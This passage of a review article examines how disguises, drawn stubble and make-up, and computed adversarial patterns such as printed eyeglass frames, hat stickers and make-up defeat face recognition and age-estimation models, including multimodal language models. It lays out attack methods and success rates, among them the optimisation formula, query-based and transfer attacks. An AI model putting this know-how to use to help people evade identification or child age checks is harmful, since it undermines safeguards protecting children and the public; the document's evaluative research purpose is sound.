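Choosing the best configuration for every cell overstates the software's accuracy, because the owner of a real gate has to pick one configuration before anyone arrives. Luck inflates the best scores further because the groups are so small. If 54 independent systems each had a 30 percent chance of recognising each of eight people, the best of them would recognise at least five about 96 percent of the time. The 54 configurations share models and detectors, so the real effect is smaller, but the true accuracy of any one configuration is probably well below the figures in the table, and many scored zero against the snoods.

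The accuracy figures also seem to leave out clips in which the program named nobody. For white participants in the snood with blobs, the best configuration returned a name only six times across all clips, compared with 391 times for bare faces. It could have correctly identified at most six people, less than 30 percent of the group, yet its reported accuracy is 33 percent. A configuration that rarely names anyone can apparently still rank as the most accurate.

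The number of names returned in Petrelli and colleagues' tests probably leaves out faces that the program found but could not match to anyone, so the results don't show how often each disguise prevented detection. The researchers treat a low count as a sign that the program found no face. But on the same clips of bare-faced white participants, with the same detector and recognition model, the count was 391, 414 or 222 depending on the distance measure, which plays no part in finding faces.

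The test also favored the disguises because the designers' ideas had already beaten two of the same recognition models in the laboratory. Two changes made for comfort and safety worked against the disguises: the team replaced the ultraviolet lamps of the original glasses with weaker visible light and simplified the pattern of the rainbow hat. The team avoided commercial software to protect the participants' data, so the results may not apply to the systems that police forces and airports buy.

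For one fixed configuration, the team also used logistic regression to estimate each disguise's effect. A coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\beta}$. The lined snood had a coefficient of −3.00, so it cut the odds to about a twentieth of those for a bare face ($e^{-3.00} \approx 0.05$). The other coefficients were −2.31 for blobs, −1.50 for crosses, −1.42 for the goggles and −0.86 for the lit halo hat. The very narrow error margins suggest that the analysis treated every frame as a separate observation. Frames of one person look alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

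The three snoods differed mainly in their printed pattern, yet the odds of recognition were about 4.5 times as high with crosses as with lines. The pattern evidently matters as well as the fabric. Lines may hide more of the face than crosses, or a network may detect them as the edges of facial features. A plain snood would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but nobody wore one.

### The wrong name

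The disguises also led the software to mistake some participants for others. It misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. The first count covers one condition and the second covers ten, so the average per condition rose from 55 to about 95, less than double.

Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the man has a "common face". But when they ran newer models on the same clips, the most frequent wrong answer was a different participant, an Indian woman. Who is wrongly named seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the person's face. If a disguise hides what is distinctive about a face, its embedding may shift towards whichever stored face the model places nearest, as Chen and colleagues' idea of an "average" face would predict. The reason makes little difference to the person wrongly named, and Petrelli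 and colleagues want a human to take responsibility for every identification.

### Newer models and a larger database

In January 2024 the team repeated the analysis with three newer models. The strongest, QMagFace, accounts for the quality of each image when comparing faces. The team ran one configuration of QMagFace with the original database of 39 people and with an enlarged one with 3,000 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table gives the percentage of white participants whom the software identified.

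| Condition | Best of 2023, small database | Best of 2024, small database | One QMagFace configuration, small database | Same configuration, large database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Glasses, light off | 73 | 86 | 82 | 81 |
| Halo hat, light on | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
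| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |

With the best configurations, accuracy on the lined snood rose from 18 to 76 percent in a year. The newer score falls to 62 percent when one configuration has to handle everything, and to 20 percent when the database is also larger. Nobody ran the 2023 models on the larger database, so the improvement there could still be substantial, but 20 percent is too low to call the problem solved.

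The larger database made almost no difference for people without a disguise. A bare face is usually far more similar to its owner's photograph than to any stranger's, so adding 3,000 strangers rarely produces a closer match. A snood makes the face less similar to the right photograph, and a stranger's photograph is then often the closer match. A developer who tested only bare faces would conclude that database size hardly mattered.

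With goggles, accuracy in the smaller groups also fell when the database was larger, from 67 to 11 percent for brown participants and from 38 to 12 percent for black participants. A few other figures rose slightly because some votes moved from a wrong name to the added faces, leaving the right name with the most. Police databases can hold millions of photographs, so a database of 3,000 is still a mild test.

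The halo hat remained a problem for white participants. In the small database, turning on its light reduced QMagFace's accuracy from 86 to 32 percent for white participants and from 100 to 89 percent for brown participants, while accuracy for black participants stayed at 75 percent. Because the configuration was the same throughout, these results are better evidence of a difference between the groups than the 2023 results.

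*A Combined Feature-Based Framework* recommends reporting accuracy separately for each kind of variation, and these results show why. QMagFace identified about 58 percent of white participants in the large database, averaged over all 11 conditions. That average includes 95 percent for bare faces and 20 percent for the lined snood, so it would mislead both an airport that bans face coverings and police watching a street in winter.

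The team added four frames from each person's undisguised video to the database, expecting better recognition, but accuracy on the undisguised clips fell by about 20 percent. The researchers suspect that extra images reduce the separation between different people in the database. But the clips contained those same frames, or nearly identical ones, which should have made the task easier. An error in the processing is at least as likely, so the result needs checking.

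### Face paint and tattoos

Paint leaves the shape of the face unchanged but can alter its apparent edges and shading. In Petrelli and colleagues' laboratory trials, most make-up failed to prevent recognition, perhaps because it emphasises facial features. A geometric design prevented recognition both when painted on and when cast on the face by a small projector. The pattern was probably responsible, since the paint and the light had nothing else in common. A mask printed with a nose and mouth failed, as did a projection of another person's face, although researchers who had computed similar disguises to fool a model reported success.

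The researchers tried the paint on themselves and did not include it in the test with 39 people, so there is no failure rate for it. They also printed patterns on a thin adhesive film that sits on the skin like a large tattoo. Only two researchers wore it, because the team considered it too intrusive for volunteers.

Unlike the other disguises, a tattoo is permanent. If the person already had it when the stored photograph was taken, it may even help a system recognise them. It becomes a problem when it is newer than the photograph. The snood results suggest that a dense pattern over the nose and eyes would matter much more than a small design on a cheek.

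### People looking at disguised faces

A human check is only useful if people can see through a disguise. Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, asked 26 volunteers to disguise themselves for three photographs. In one they tried not to look like themselves, in another they tried to look like someone who resembled them, and in the third they tried to look like someone chosen at random. The volunteers had several weeks to plan, could ask for props and make-up, and could win £50 for the best disguise. They could not wear hats, scarves or masks, since a passport officer would ask people to remove them.

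Thirty students who didn't know the volunteers then looked at 156 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed one person or two. They were right for 95 percent of the undisguised pairs and 77 percent of the disguised ones. Accuracy fell by 35 points when volunteers had tried to look unlike themselves and by 9 when they had tried to look like somebody else. Noyes and Jenkins point out that there are many more ways to look unlike yourself than to look like a particular other person. Any new hair colour helps you look unlike yourself, but it helps you look like another person only if it matches theirs.

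A second group of 30 students knew in advance that half the pairs would involve a disguise. They did not do better by a statistically significant margin, and they still failed to recognise about a third of the people who had tried to look unlike themselves. Job experience may not help much either. Noyes and Jenkins cite an earlier study in which trained passport officers were no more accurate than students at matching unfamiliar faces.

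Knowing the person helped. Thirty friends and colleagues of the volunteers were right for 87 percent of the pairs in which someone had tried to look unlike themselves, and for about 98 percent of the other pairs. They had more training in psychology than the students, but Noyes and Jenkins think this is unlikely to explain the difference, since such training doesn't seem to improve face matching.

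Comparing these scores with the software's doesn't show which is better, because the tests differed. The students compared two photographs, so they could have been right half the time by guessing, while the software had to pick one name out of at least 39. The students' photographs also included no covered faces, and the software's included no new haircuts or changes of style.

Expressive faces had led people to confuse two actors with each other, but these disguises mainly led them to see one person as two. Software made the same mistake with snoods and goggles. A reviewer may therefore catch some of the wrong names a system returns, but is less likely to find a match it has missed. Even if the right person is on the candidate list, a reviewer who has never met them may reject them.

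## Drawn facial hair and make-up in age checks

An age check doesn't compare a face with a stored photograph, so a person trying to pass one only needs to look a few years older. Facial hair is an obvious choice. Few boys can grow a beard before their late teens, so a model can reasonably treat a beard as evidence of adulthood, but a child can draw one with a pencil. Lipstick is weaker evidence of age because children can wear it too, so a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

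### When two extra years matter

Sarridis and colleagues used an age limit of 13, the same as Instagram and Facebook. If a drawing adds $s$ years to a child's estimated age $f(x)$, it turns a correct refusal into a wrong acceptance only when

$$13 - s \le f(x) < 13$$

With two extra years, only children with estimates from 11 up to 13 are affected.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Effect on an underage child |
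|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | Still refused |
| 10.5 | 12.5 | Still refused |
| 11.5 | 13.5 | Now wrongly accepted |
| 14 | 16 | Wrongly accepted both times |

The formula does not include the child's true age. A seven-year-old whose age the model estimates as 12 needs an estimate only one year higher to pass, while a twelve-year-old estimated to be 9 needs one four years higher.

Age estimates can change from day to day even when nothing is drawn on the face. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's continuing study of age estimation, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The estimates changed by an average of 1 to 3 years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Kalina held the camera in almost the same way each time, so the likely causes are his hair, his clothes,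 the lighting and noise in the camera's sensor.

The team also analysed a one-minute video of one person. The estimates varied more when the person talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher with thick-rimmed glasses than without. One face can't show how large these effects usually are, but expressions evidently affect age estimates as well as recognition.

Ordinary variation between photographs can push an age estimate up or down, so a service that allows several attempts will accept more underage users than a test of single photographs would show. If each photograph had an independent 10 percent chance of producing too high an estimate, the chance that at least one of three would do so is 27 percent. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test repeated attempts.

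### Four drawings and seven models

In a July 2026 study, Sarridis and colleagues tested drawn beard stubble, a moustache, lipstick and eye make-up. Three of their seven models (FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age) are ordinary vision models. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 were first trained on pictures paired with text, and an outside developer then trained the versions in this study to choose an age group. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are multimodal language models, which the team prompted to give an age as a single whole number.

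The photos of children came from three public collections: UTKFace (ages 6 to 12), Adience (age groups 4 to 6 and 8 to 13) and FairFace (ages 3 to 9), which shares its name with one of the models. The older Adience group includes some 13-year-olds, who are old enough to pass the age check, so a few of the results counted as errors in that group may be correct.

The table shows each model's flip rate, averaged over the three collections. The second column gives the model's mean absolute error on a separate set of unaltered photographs, half of which show people old enough to pass the age check.

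| Model | Average error (years) | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| FairFace | 3.4 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
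| All seven | 5.1 | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Stubble lowered the average true negative rate from 87.9 to 71.2 percent. Lipstick lowered it to 80.7 percent and eye make-up to 86.8, while the moustache left it at 87.9.

MiVOLO raises the average flip rate for stubble from about 15 percent to 20.8 percent. Its own rate reached 61.4 percent on the FairFace photographs, even though those children were all under 10. MiVOLO is designed to use a person's body as well as the face, but these collections contain only cropped faces, so it might do better on pictures that show the body.

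A model's accuracy on unaltered faces was a poor guide to how often drawings changed its answers. ViT-Age, FairFace and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same average error, but drawn stubble flipped 23, 19 and 3 percent of their correct answers, respectively. The models also had different weaknesses. SigLIP2 was more sensitive to lipstick than to stubble, so a developer who tested it only with drawn facial hair would miss its biggest weakness.

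The average change in estimated age can also be misleading. On UTKFace, stubble raised both MetaCLIP2's and LLaVA-1.6's estimates by an average of 1.5 years, but it made 23.6 percent of MetaCLIP2's correct answers wrong and only 7.3 percent of LLaVA-1.6's. Presumably, LLaVA-1.6 had estimated fewer children to be just below the age limit, or stubble changed its estimates more uniformly.

### Why some drawings made the check stricter

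MiVOLO correctly classed 80.4 percent of the unaltered UTKFace children as underage. Stubble flipped 61.0 percent of those correct answers:

$$0.804 \times 0.610 \approx 0.490$$

That loss of 49 percentage points leaves a true negative rate of 31.4 percent. Sarridis and colleagues measured 31.3 percent, so the stubble corrected almost none of the model's earlier mistakes.

The drawn moustache had the opposite effect on the same model and children, raising MiVOLO's TNR from 80.4 to 86.7 percent. It made 0.6 percent of the correct answers wrong, so to produce that rise it must have corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Eye make-up also raised MetaCLIP2's TNR by 4 to 9 points on all three collections.

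A flat, dark moustache may look more like children's party face paint than hair. The study didn't test this explanation, but it did test more realistic drawings, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to repaint part of each face with a beard, a moustache or make-up.

| Change | Flip rate, simple drawing | Flip rate, realistic version | Average change in estimated age, simple | Average change in estimated age, realistic |
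|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 36.3% | +2.9 years | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% | +1.6 years | +1.3 years |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 9.8% | −0.2 years | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% | +0.1 years | +2.3 years |

Realism made the moustache about six times as effective but made no clear difference for lipstick, perhaps because a flat red shape already looks like lipstick. Some of the difference for facial hair could come from the image generator, which may also make the skin or jaw look more adult when it adds a beard. Repainting the same area without hair would show how much this matters.

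### The boy with the eyebrow pencil

Britain's Online Safety Act has made age checks common on services that children use. *Are children safer online?* (2026), by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, summarises research on how families have experienced the new rules. One mother told the organisation that her 12-year-old son had drawn on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil and that a check had then verified him as 15. Wired covered the story in 2026 under the headline *A Kid With a Fake Mustache Tricked an Online Age-Verification Tool*.

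The boy may well have passed, but we can't tell whether the moustache was responsible. Nobody has described an attempt without it. The best models in the Sarridis study were off by about three years on average, so a model could take a 12-year-old for 15 without any moustache. In that study, roughly five in six of the children who passed with a simple drawn moustache had already passed without one, compared with closer to half for the realistic moustache. A careful pencil drawing on real skin could be more or less convincing than either.

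The story is also weak evidence of how often children try this. Euronews (2026) reported that some children had bypassed checks by drawing fake moustaches, but the account it described came from one mother. The survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents gives better evidence about other methods. According to Fortune (2026), 32 percent of the children said they had bypassed an age check in the previous two months. The most common methods, none of which depends on an error by an age estimator, were a false birthday (13 percent), someone else's login (9 percent) and someone else's device (8 percent).

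### Margins and "Challenge 25"

Age estimates are too imprecise for a service to enforce a limit of 18 by accepting everyone estimated to be 18 or older, so many services add a margin. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, people estimated to be at least 25 pass, and everyone else has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document.

Hanaoka and colleagues tested this rule on photographs from US immigration offices. The table shows how often three algorithms estimated that a person of each age was at least 25. The figures, from August 2025, are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

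| True age | Regula | Yoti (third version) | AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds let through to 0.5 percent for Regula, 1.9 percent for Yoti and 26.3 percent for AIlu. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the extra three years, since AIlu at 28 still let through far more 17-year-olds than Regula did at 25.

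A margin inconveniences adults by sending some of them to a second check. If a service had equal numbers of users of every age from 18 to 71, Regula's algorithm would send 12.6 percent of them to a second check at a challenge age of 25, and 25.5 percent at 31. Most of these checks result from the rule rather than errors. Seven of the 54 ages are below 25 and 13 are below 31, so a perfect estimator would send 13.0 percent at 25 and 24.1 percent at 31. Yoti's algorithm would send only 9.2 percent at 25, because it estimated some people under 25 to be 25 or older.

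A seven-year margin is larger than the average effect of drawn stubble, 2.9 years, so it should stop many children who would otherwise pass. It would give less protection with MiVOLO, whose estimates rose by 6.8 to 8.6 years. Neither study tested a margin against disguises, because Sarridis and colleagues used no margin and Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of cosmetics or disguises.

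Margins also work less well for a limit of 13, because a challenge age of 20 would send nearly all teenagers to a second check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has said current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

NIST publishes separate results for younger users. In October 2024, a Yoti algorithm had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Its false positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3 percent, the third lowest. On unaltered UTKFace photographs of children aged 6 to 12, the models in the Sarridis study wrongly accepted between 2 percent (LLaVA-1.6) and 32 percent (MetaCLIP2). The comparison is rough because the photographs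 and age groups differ, but it suggests that open models are not always worse than commercial ones.

More recent NIST results are harder to compare. In May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25, 1.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the August 2025 report, the best algorithms had a rate of 0.3 percent on the immigration-office photographs, averaged over ages 13 to 17 with less weight on the youngest. The 2026 figure probably uses different photographs or weights, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the technology got worse. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, noted that the rankings change with the weighting of ages, the people tested, the image resolution and the threshold.

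NIST's four main collections consist of visa photographs, police mugshots, immigration-office portraits and webcam pictures from border crossings, rather than selfies. According to NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for one algorithm, people took off their glasses for the office portraits and sat in front of a plain background. The border pictures often have poor light or a turned head. Yoti's third version had an average error of 3.3 years on office portraits of 18- to 24-year-olds and 4.3 years on border pictures. A selfie from a child's bedroom may be more like the border pictures than the office portraits.

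### Differences between groups

Sarridis and colleagues also compared flip rates, averaged across the models, by sex and ethnicity on the FairFace photographs. Stubble flipped 24.0 percent of the correct answers for Indian children and 23.7 percent for Black children, compared with 17.7 percent for white children and 13.9 percent for East Asian children. The flip rate for lipstick was highest for Black children (11.4 percent) and lowest for East Asian children (6.1 percent).

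| Drawing | Flip rate, boys | Flip rate, girls |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 17.9% | 19.2% |
| Lipstick | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Eye make-up | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Moustache | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The study concludes that all four drawings affected girls more than boys. The difference for eye make-up is large in relative terms, but the one for the moustache is too small to mean anything.

A group may have a higher flip rate because the drawing raises its estimates by more, or because its unaltered estimates are already closer to the limit. NIST's results make the second explanation plausible for girls. Under a Challenge 25 rule, Yoti's third version wrongly accepted 0.8 percent of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.6 percent of girls. Regula's rates were 0.3 and 1.2 percent. Most other algorithms also wrongly accepted a higher share of girls, though an early version from Neurotechnology wrongly accepted more boys (24.8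 percent) than girls (17.8 percent).

The same Neurotechnology algorithm had a far larger gap between regions of birth. It estimated that 6 percent of 17-year-old males from Eastern Europe were at least 25, compared with 84 percent of those from West Africa. Regula's highest rate for any of the six regions was about 3 percent, so age estimation doesn't have to produce large differences between ethnic groups.

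### Retraining with a few altered photographs

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether developers could fix the problem without rebuilding their models. They kept each model's main network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to separate underage people from those old enough to pass. They added photographs with the simple drawings to the training set, in numbers equal to 1, 5 or 10 percent of the underage examples.

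The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a classifier can perform badly on a rare kind of photograph and still have a low average error. The most successful alternative, BPA, groups training photographs with similar features into clusters and reweights the clusters so that unusual cases count for more. It does not need labels that identify the altered photographs.

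The table gives each model's worst-group TNR on the FairFace photographs, which is its lowest TNR across the four drawings. The first column of results comes from the original age estimates. The other two come from the new classifiers, both trained with 1 percent altered photographs.

| Model | Original estimates | Ordinary training | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 29.8% | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 61.6% | 87.2% | 93.2% |
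| MetaCLIP2 | 64.6% | 78.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-Age | 73.0% | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9% | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| FairFace | 88.4% | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97.5% | 89.2% | 95.4% |

MiVOLO's rise from 59.2 to 93.0 percent therefore measures the difference between two training methods, not the effect of adding altered photographs to the training data. The team didn't change MiVOLO's network, so the network must already have contained enough information to tell most children with drawn stubble from adults. LLaVA-1.6, by contrast, did slightly better with its original estimates than with either new classifier.

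Ordinary training worked better with more altered examples. MiVOLO's worst-group true negative rate (TNR) reached 73.9 percent when 5 percent of the training photographs were altered and 81.4 percent when 10 percent were. The special training methods had less predictable effects. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, raised MiVOLO's rate to 71.0 percent with 1 percent altered photographs but lowered ViT-Age's from 80.6 to 77.3 percent.

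These results measure only how well the classifiers recognise underage children. A classifier that became stricter with everyone would also get a higher TNR, but it would turn away more people who are old enough. Before using such a classifier, a developer would need to check what share of teenagers and adults still pass. The training and test drawings came from the same software, so the gains may be smaller for real make-up or for a change the classifier has never seen.

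### What a complete age check might catch

Sarridis and colleagues tested age estimators on their own. A complete service usually adds a liveness check and may also use information about the account or network. They did not test how many of the children who fooled an estimator would also get past these other checks.

A liveness check alone may not help much, because a child with a drawn-on moustache is a living person. The service would need a separate check for make-up or an age estimator that make-up doesn't affect. Account information could be more useful, for example when the estimated age is 15 but most of the account's contacts are ten-year-olds.

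In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution* responds to the study by calling age assurance "a layered affair" and pointing to both retraining and multiple checks. A layered design is reasonable, but the article gives no figures for how many altered faces the extra layers would stop.

The choice of models also limits how far the study's results apply to current services. Its two multimodal language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The team did not test the commercial algorithms in NIST's evaluation, and it simulated every drawing on a computer. Sarridis and colleagues recommend a test with real make-up. A provider could run one by photographing volunteers above and below the age limit, with and without make-up, and recording the decision at each stage of its system.

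## Patterns computed to fool a particular model

Sarridis and colleagues drew the same kind of stubble on every child, regardless of which model would estimate the age. Optimised patterns are computed to fool a particular model. Software alters a pattern slightly, measures how the model's score changes, and repeats this many times until the score has moved far enough. Researchers have worn the resulting patterns as spectacle frames, hat stickers, make-up and face paint. In edited photographs, such patterns can defeat recognition almost every time. On real faces, their success ranges from nearly complete to almost none, depending on the model and on how easy the person was to recognise without the pattern.

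### What the software computes

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers fit the photographs. To compute a pattern, software leaves the weights alone and adjusts part of the photograph. It follows the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. For dodging, it looks for the pattern $r$ that makes a person least similar to their own stored photograph:

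$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\cos\big(e(t(x, r)),\; e_{\text{self}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of the person, and $t$ places the pattern on it with a random change of position, pose or light. The network $e$ turns the result into an embedding, and $e_{\text{self}}$ is the embedding of the stored photograph. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these photographs and changes. The set $\mathcal{R}$ limits where the pattern can go, for example to the front of a spectacle frame. For impersonation, the software replaces $e_{\text{self}}$ with the target's embedding and maximizes the average instead of minimizing it.

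The average matters because a pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the head turns. The table gives invented similarities for two patterns.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Turned left | Turned right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Software that used only the frontal photograph would choose pattern A. At a threshold of 0.40, A prevents a match only from the front, while pattern B prevents one in all three positions. Researchers call averaging results across positions *expectation over transformation*.

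The formula for a pattern meant for printing often includes penalties for sharp jumps in colour between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture, and for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

### Spectacle frames and a hat

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, computed colours for the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5 percent of the cropped image. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The team had trained two networks to recognise them, one among 10 people and the other among 143. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each attempt succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence in the target also exceeded a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90.

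| Wearer | People known to the network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 10 | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| Second author | 10 | 97 | 88 | 75 |
| Third author | 10 | 100 | 88 | 48 |
| First author | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second author | 143 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Third author | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dodging worked nearly every time, and the smaller network's average confidence in the third author's name fell from 1.00 to 0.01. How well impersonation worked depended heavily on the target, whom the team chose at random.

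The first author, Sharif, could not fool the smaller network until he wore larger frames, which covered 10 percent of the cropped image. He was the only person wearing glasses in that network's training photographs, and the team suspects that the network had learned to treat glasses as a sign of Sharif, a shortcut that would have made it harder to fool with this disguise.

The test in which people wore the frames compared frames with computed patterns to bare faces, so it doesn't show how much effect an ordinary pair of thick frames would have had. Unlit glasses alone made white participants harder to recognise in the gate test by Petrelli and colleagues.

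The follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), trained a second network to generate eyeglass frames that both fooled the recogniser and resembled real designs. Three of the researchers tested the glasses against four networks, moving their heads as they wore them. On average, they avoided recognition in 97 percent of video frames, compared with 67 percent using the 2016 method. The older method worked at least 82 percent of the time in eight of the twelve tests but failed completely in three, all with Sharif as the wearer.

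For impersonation, the new frames had an average success rate of 68 percent, compared with 31 percent for the old ones. But when an impersonation failed, the team tried again with another randomly chosen target, so the twelve reported results took 22 targets. Counting the ten abandoned targets as complete failures would lower the new frames' average to about 37 percent.

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put the pattern on a rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. They targeted LResNet100E-IR, the network that posed expressions barely affected in the tests by Peña and colleagues. Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a sticker computed for them. In most cases, similarity to the wearer's own photograph fell by more than 0.5 compared with the same hat without a sticker. The drop was smaller only for two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

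Komkov and Petiushko don't give a success rate, because it depends on the threshold. In one benchmark, suitable thresholds for this network ranged from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the owner would accept. With the sticker, only one of the ten people kept a similarity above 0.2, so at least nine would have gone unrecognised even at the lowest of these thresholds. The bare hat is a good control for the effect of wearing a hat, but the results include no similar control for the sticker, such as one with an arbitrary pattern.

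Four of the ten people also posed with the head tilted or turned and in different light. The stickers still lowered similarity, but by less as the head tilted back and the camera saw less of the sticker.

### Knowledge of the model and transfer

Calculating a gradient requires the network's weights. Researchers call an experiment with this access *white-box*. Someone without the weights can send the system many altered photographs and watch the scores, or compute the pattern against a different model, called a *surrogate*, and hope it also works on the target.

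Sharif and colleagues tried the first approach in 2016 on Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. The service returned the three most likely names, each with a score. Their software coloured a pair of glasses in a photograph and adjusted the colours after each reply. It succeeded in all four impersonations it attempted, and each took an average of between 25 and 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. The team did not print these glasses. For dodging, they began with random colours, which worked immediately on several photographs, so some of those disguises needed no computation.

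The second approach relies on *transfer*, the tendency of a pattern computed against one model to fool others. In the 2018 study, Sharif and colleagues computed frames against one type of network and tested them on another, for dodging only.

| Computed against | Tested on | Success in edited photographs | Success when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | OpenFace | 63–88% | 44–52% |
| OpenFace | VGG | 10–12% | 20–28% |

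Frames computed against VGG fooled OpenFace much more often than frames computed against OpenFace fooled VGG. OpenFace was the weaker model, and its version for 143 people correctly identified only 85.5 percent of ordinary test photographs. A network that makes more mistakes on ordinary faces is probably easier to fool. The AdvHat stickers had a weaker effect on networks other than the one Komkov and Petiushko computed them against.

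According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), it is still a central challenge to make a pattern computed on one model transfer to a commercial system that allows no queries. Anti-spoofing checks may also detect flat accessories, so some researchers use patterned three-dimensional meshes instead. The survey reports that in physical tests such meshes got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch computed without access to a model's internals. The paper reports that the patch fooled the original model when worn, and that it also fooled a second model. That is some evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show how well the patch would work on an unfamiliar commercial system.

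### What a pattern loses on a real face

Some of the largest reported effects come from digital edits to photographs, not from anything a person could wear. In *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks in Facial Recognition Domain*, Alparslan, Alparslan and colleagues (2020) altered pixels in face photographs. Changing single pixels lowered a classifier's confidence in the right name by about 15 percent on average. That drop need not change the answer, since a confidence of 0.90 would fall to about 0.77. Changing all the pixels lowered confidence by up to 84 percent. At the strongest setting, the classifier misclassified 81.6 percent of the photographs, although a person could still identify the faces.

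Printing would destroy the faintest changes of this kind. In their 2016 study, Sharif and colleagues fooled their largest network every time by changing pixel values across the whole face by an average of 1.7. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large. A pattern for printing has to make much bigger changes, usually within a small area.

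The wearer's movements and the light then change the pattern again. In the 2018 study, each degree that a wearer's head turned away from the camera cut the odds of fooling the VGG networks by about 6 percent, so ten degrees nearly halved them. The OpenFace networks were easier to fool when the wearer's head tilted up or down. Light also affected the results. Sharif dodged recognition in 88 percent of video frames with glasses computed for several light levels, but in only 40 percent with glasses computed without allowing for changes in light.

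Few people wore the frames in these tests, and they were usually the researchers themselves. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which covers patches in general, not just those for faces, criticises physical tests in this field as often unsystematic, with many presenting isolated successes, which do not show a patch's limits.

### Ordinary make-up against computed make-up

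A fair test of a computed pattern compares it with an arbitrary pattern of similar strength on the same people. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, made this comparison with ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28.

For each participant, software marked the parts of the face that most influenced FaceNet, the surrogate model. The researchers added digital make-up there, using only everyday techniques and colours, and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the participant's face. The random make-up also looked natural and was slightly more intense on average than the computed make-up (2.85 versus 2.64 on a measure of colourfulness).

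The target was again LResNet100E-IR, which the researchers had not used to design the make-up. Each participant walked three times along a corridor with two cameras. The table shows the share of video frames in which the system identified the participant, counting only frames in which it found a face.

| Participants | No make-up | Random make-up | Computed make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
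| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

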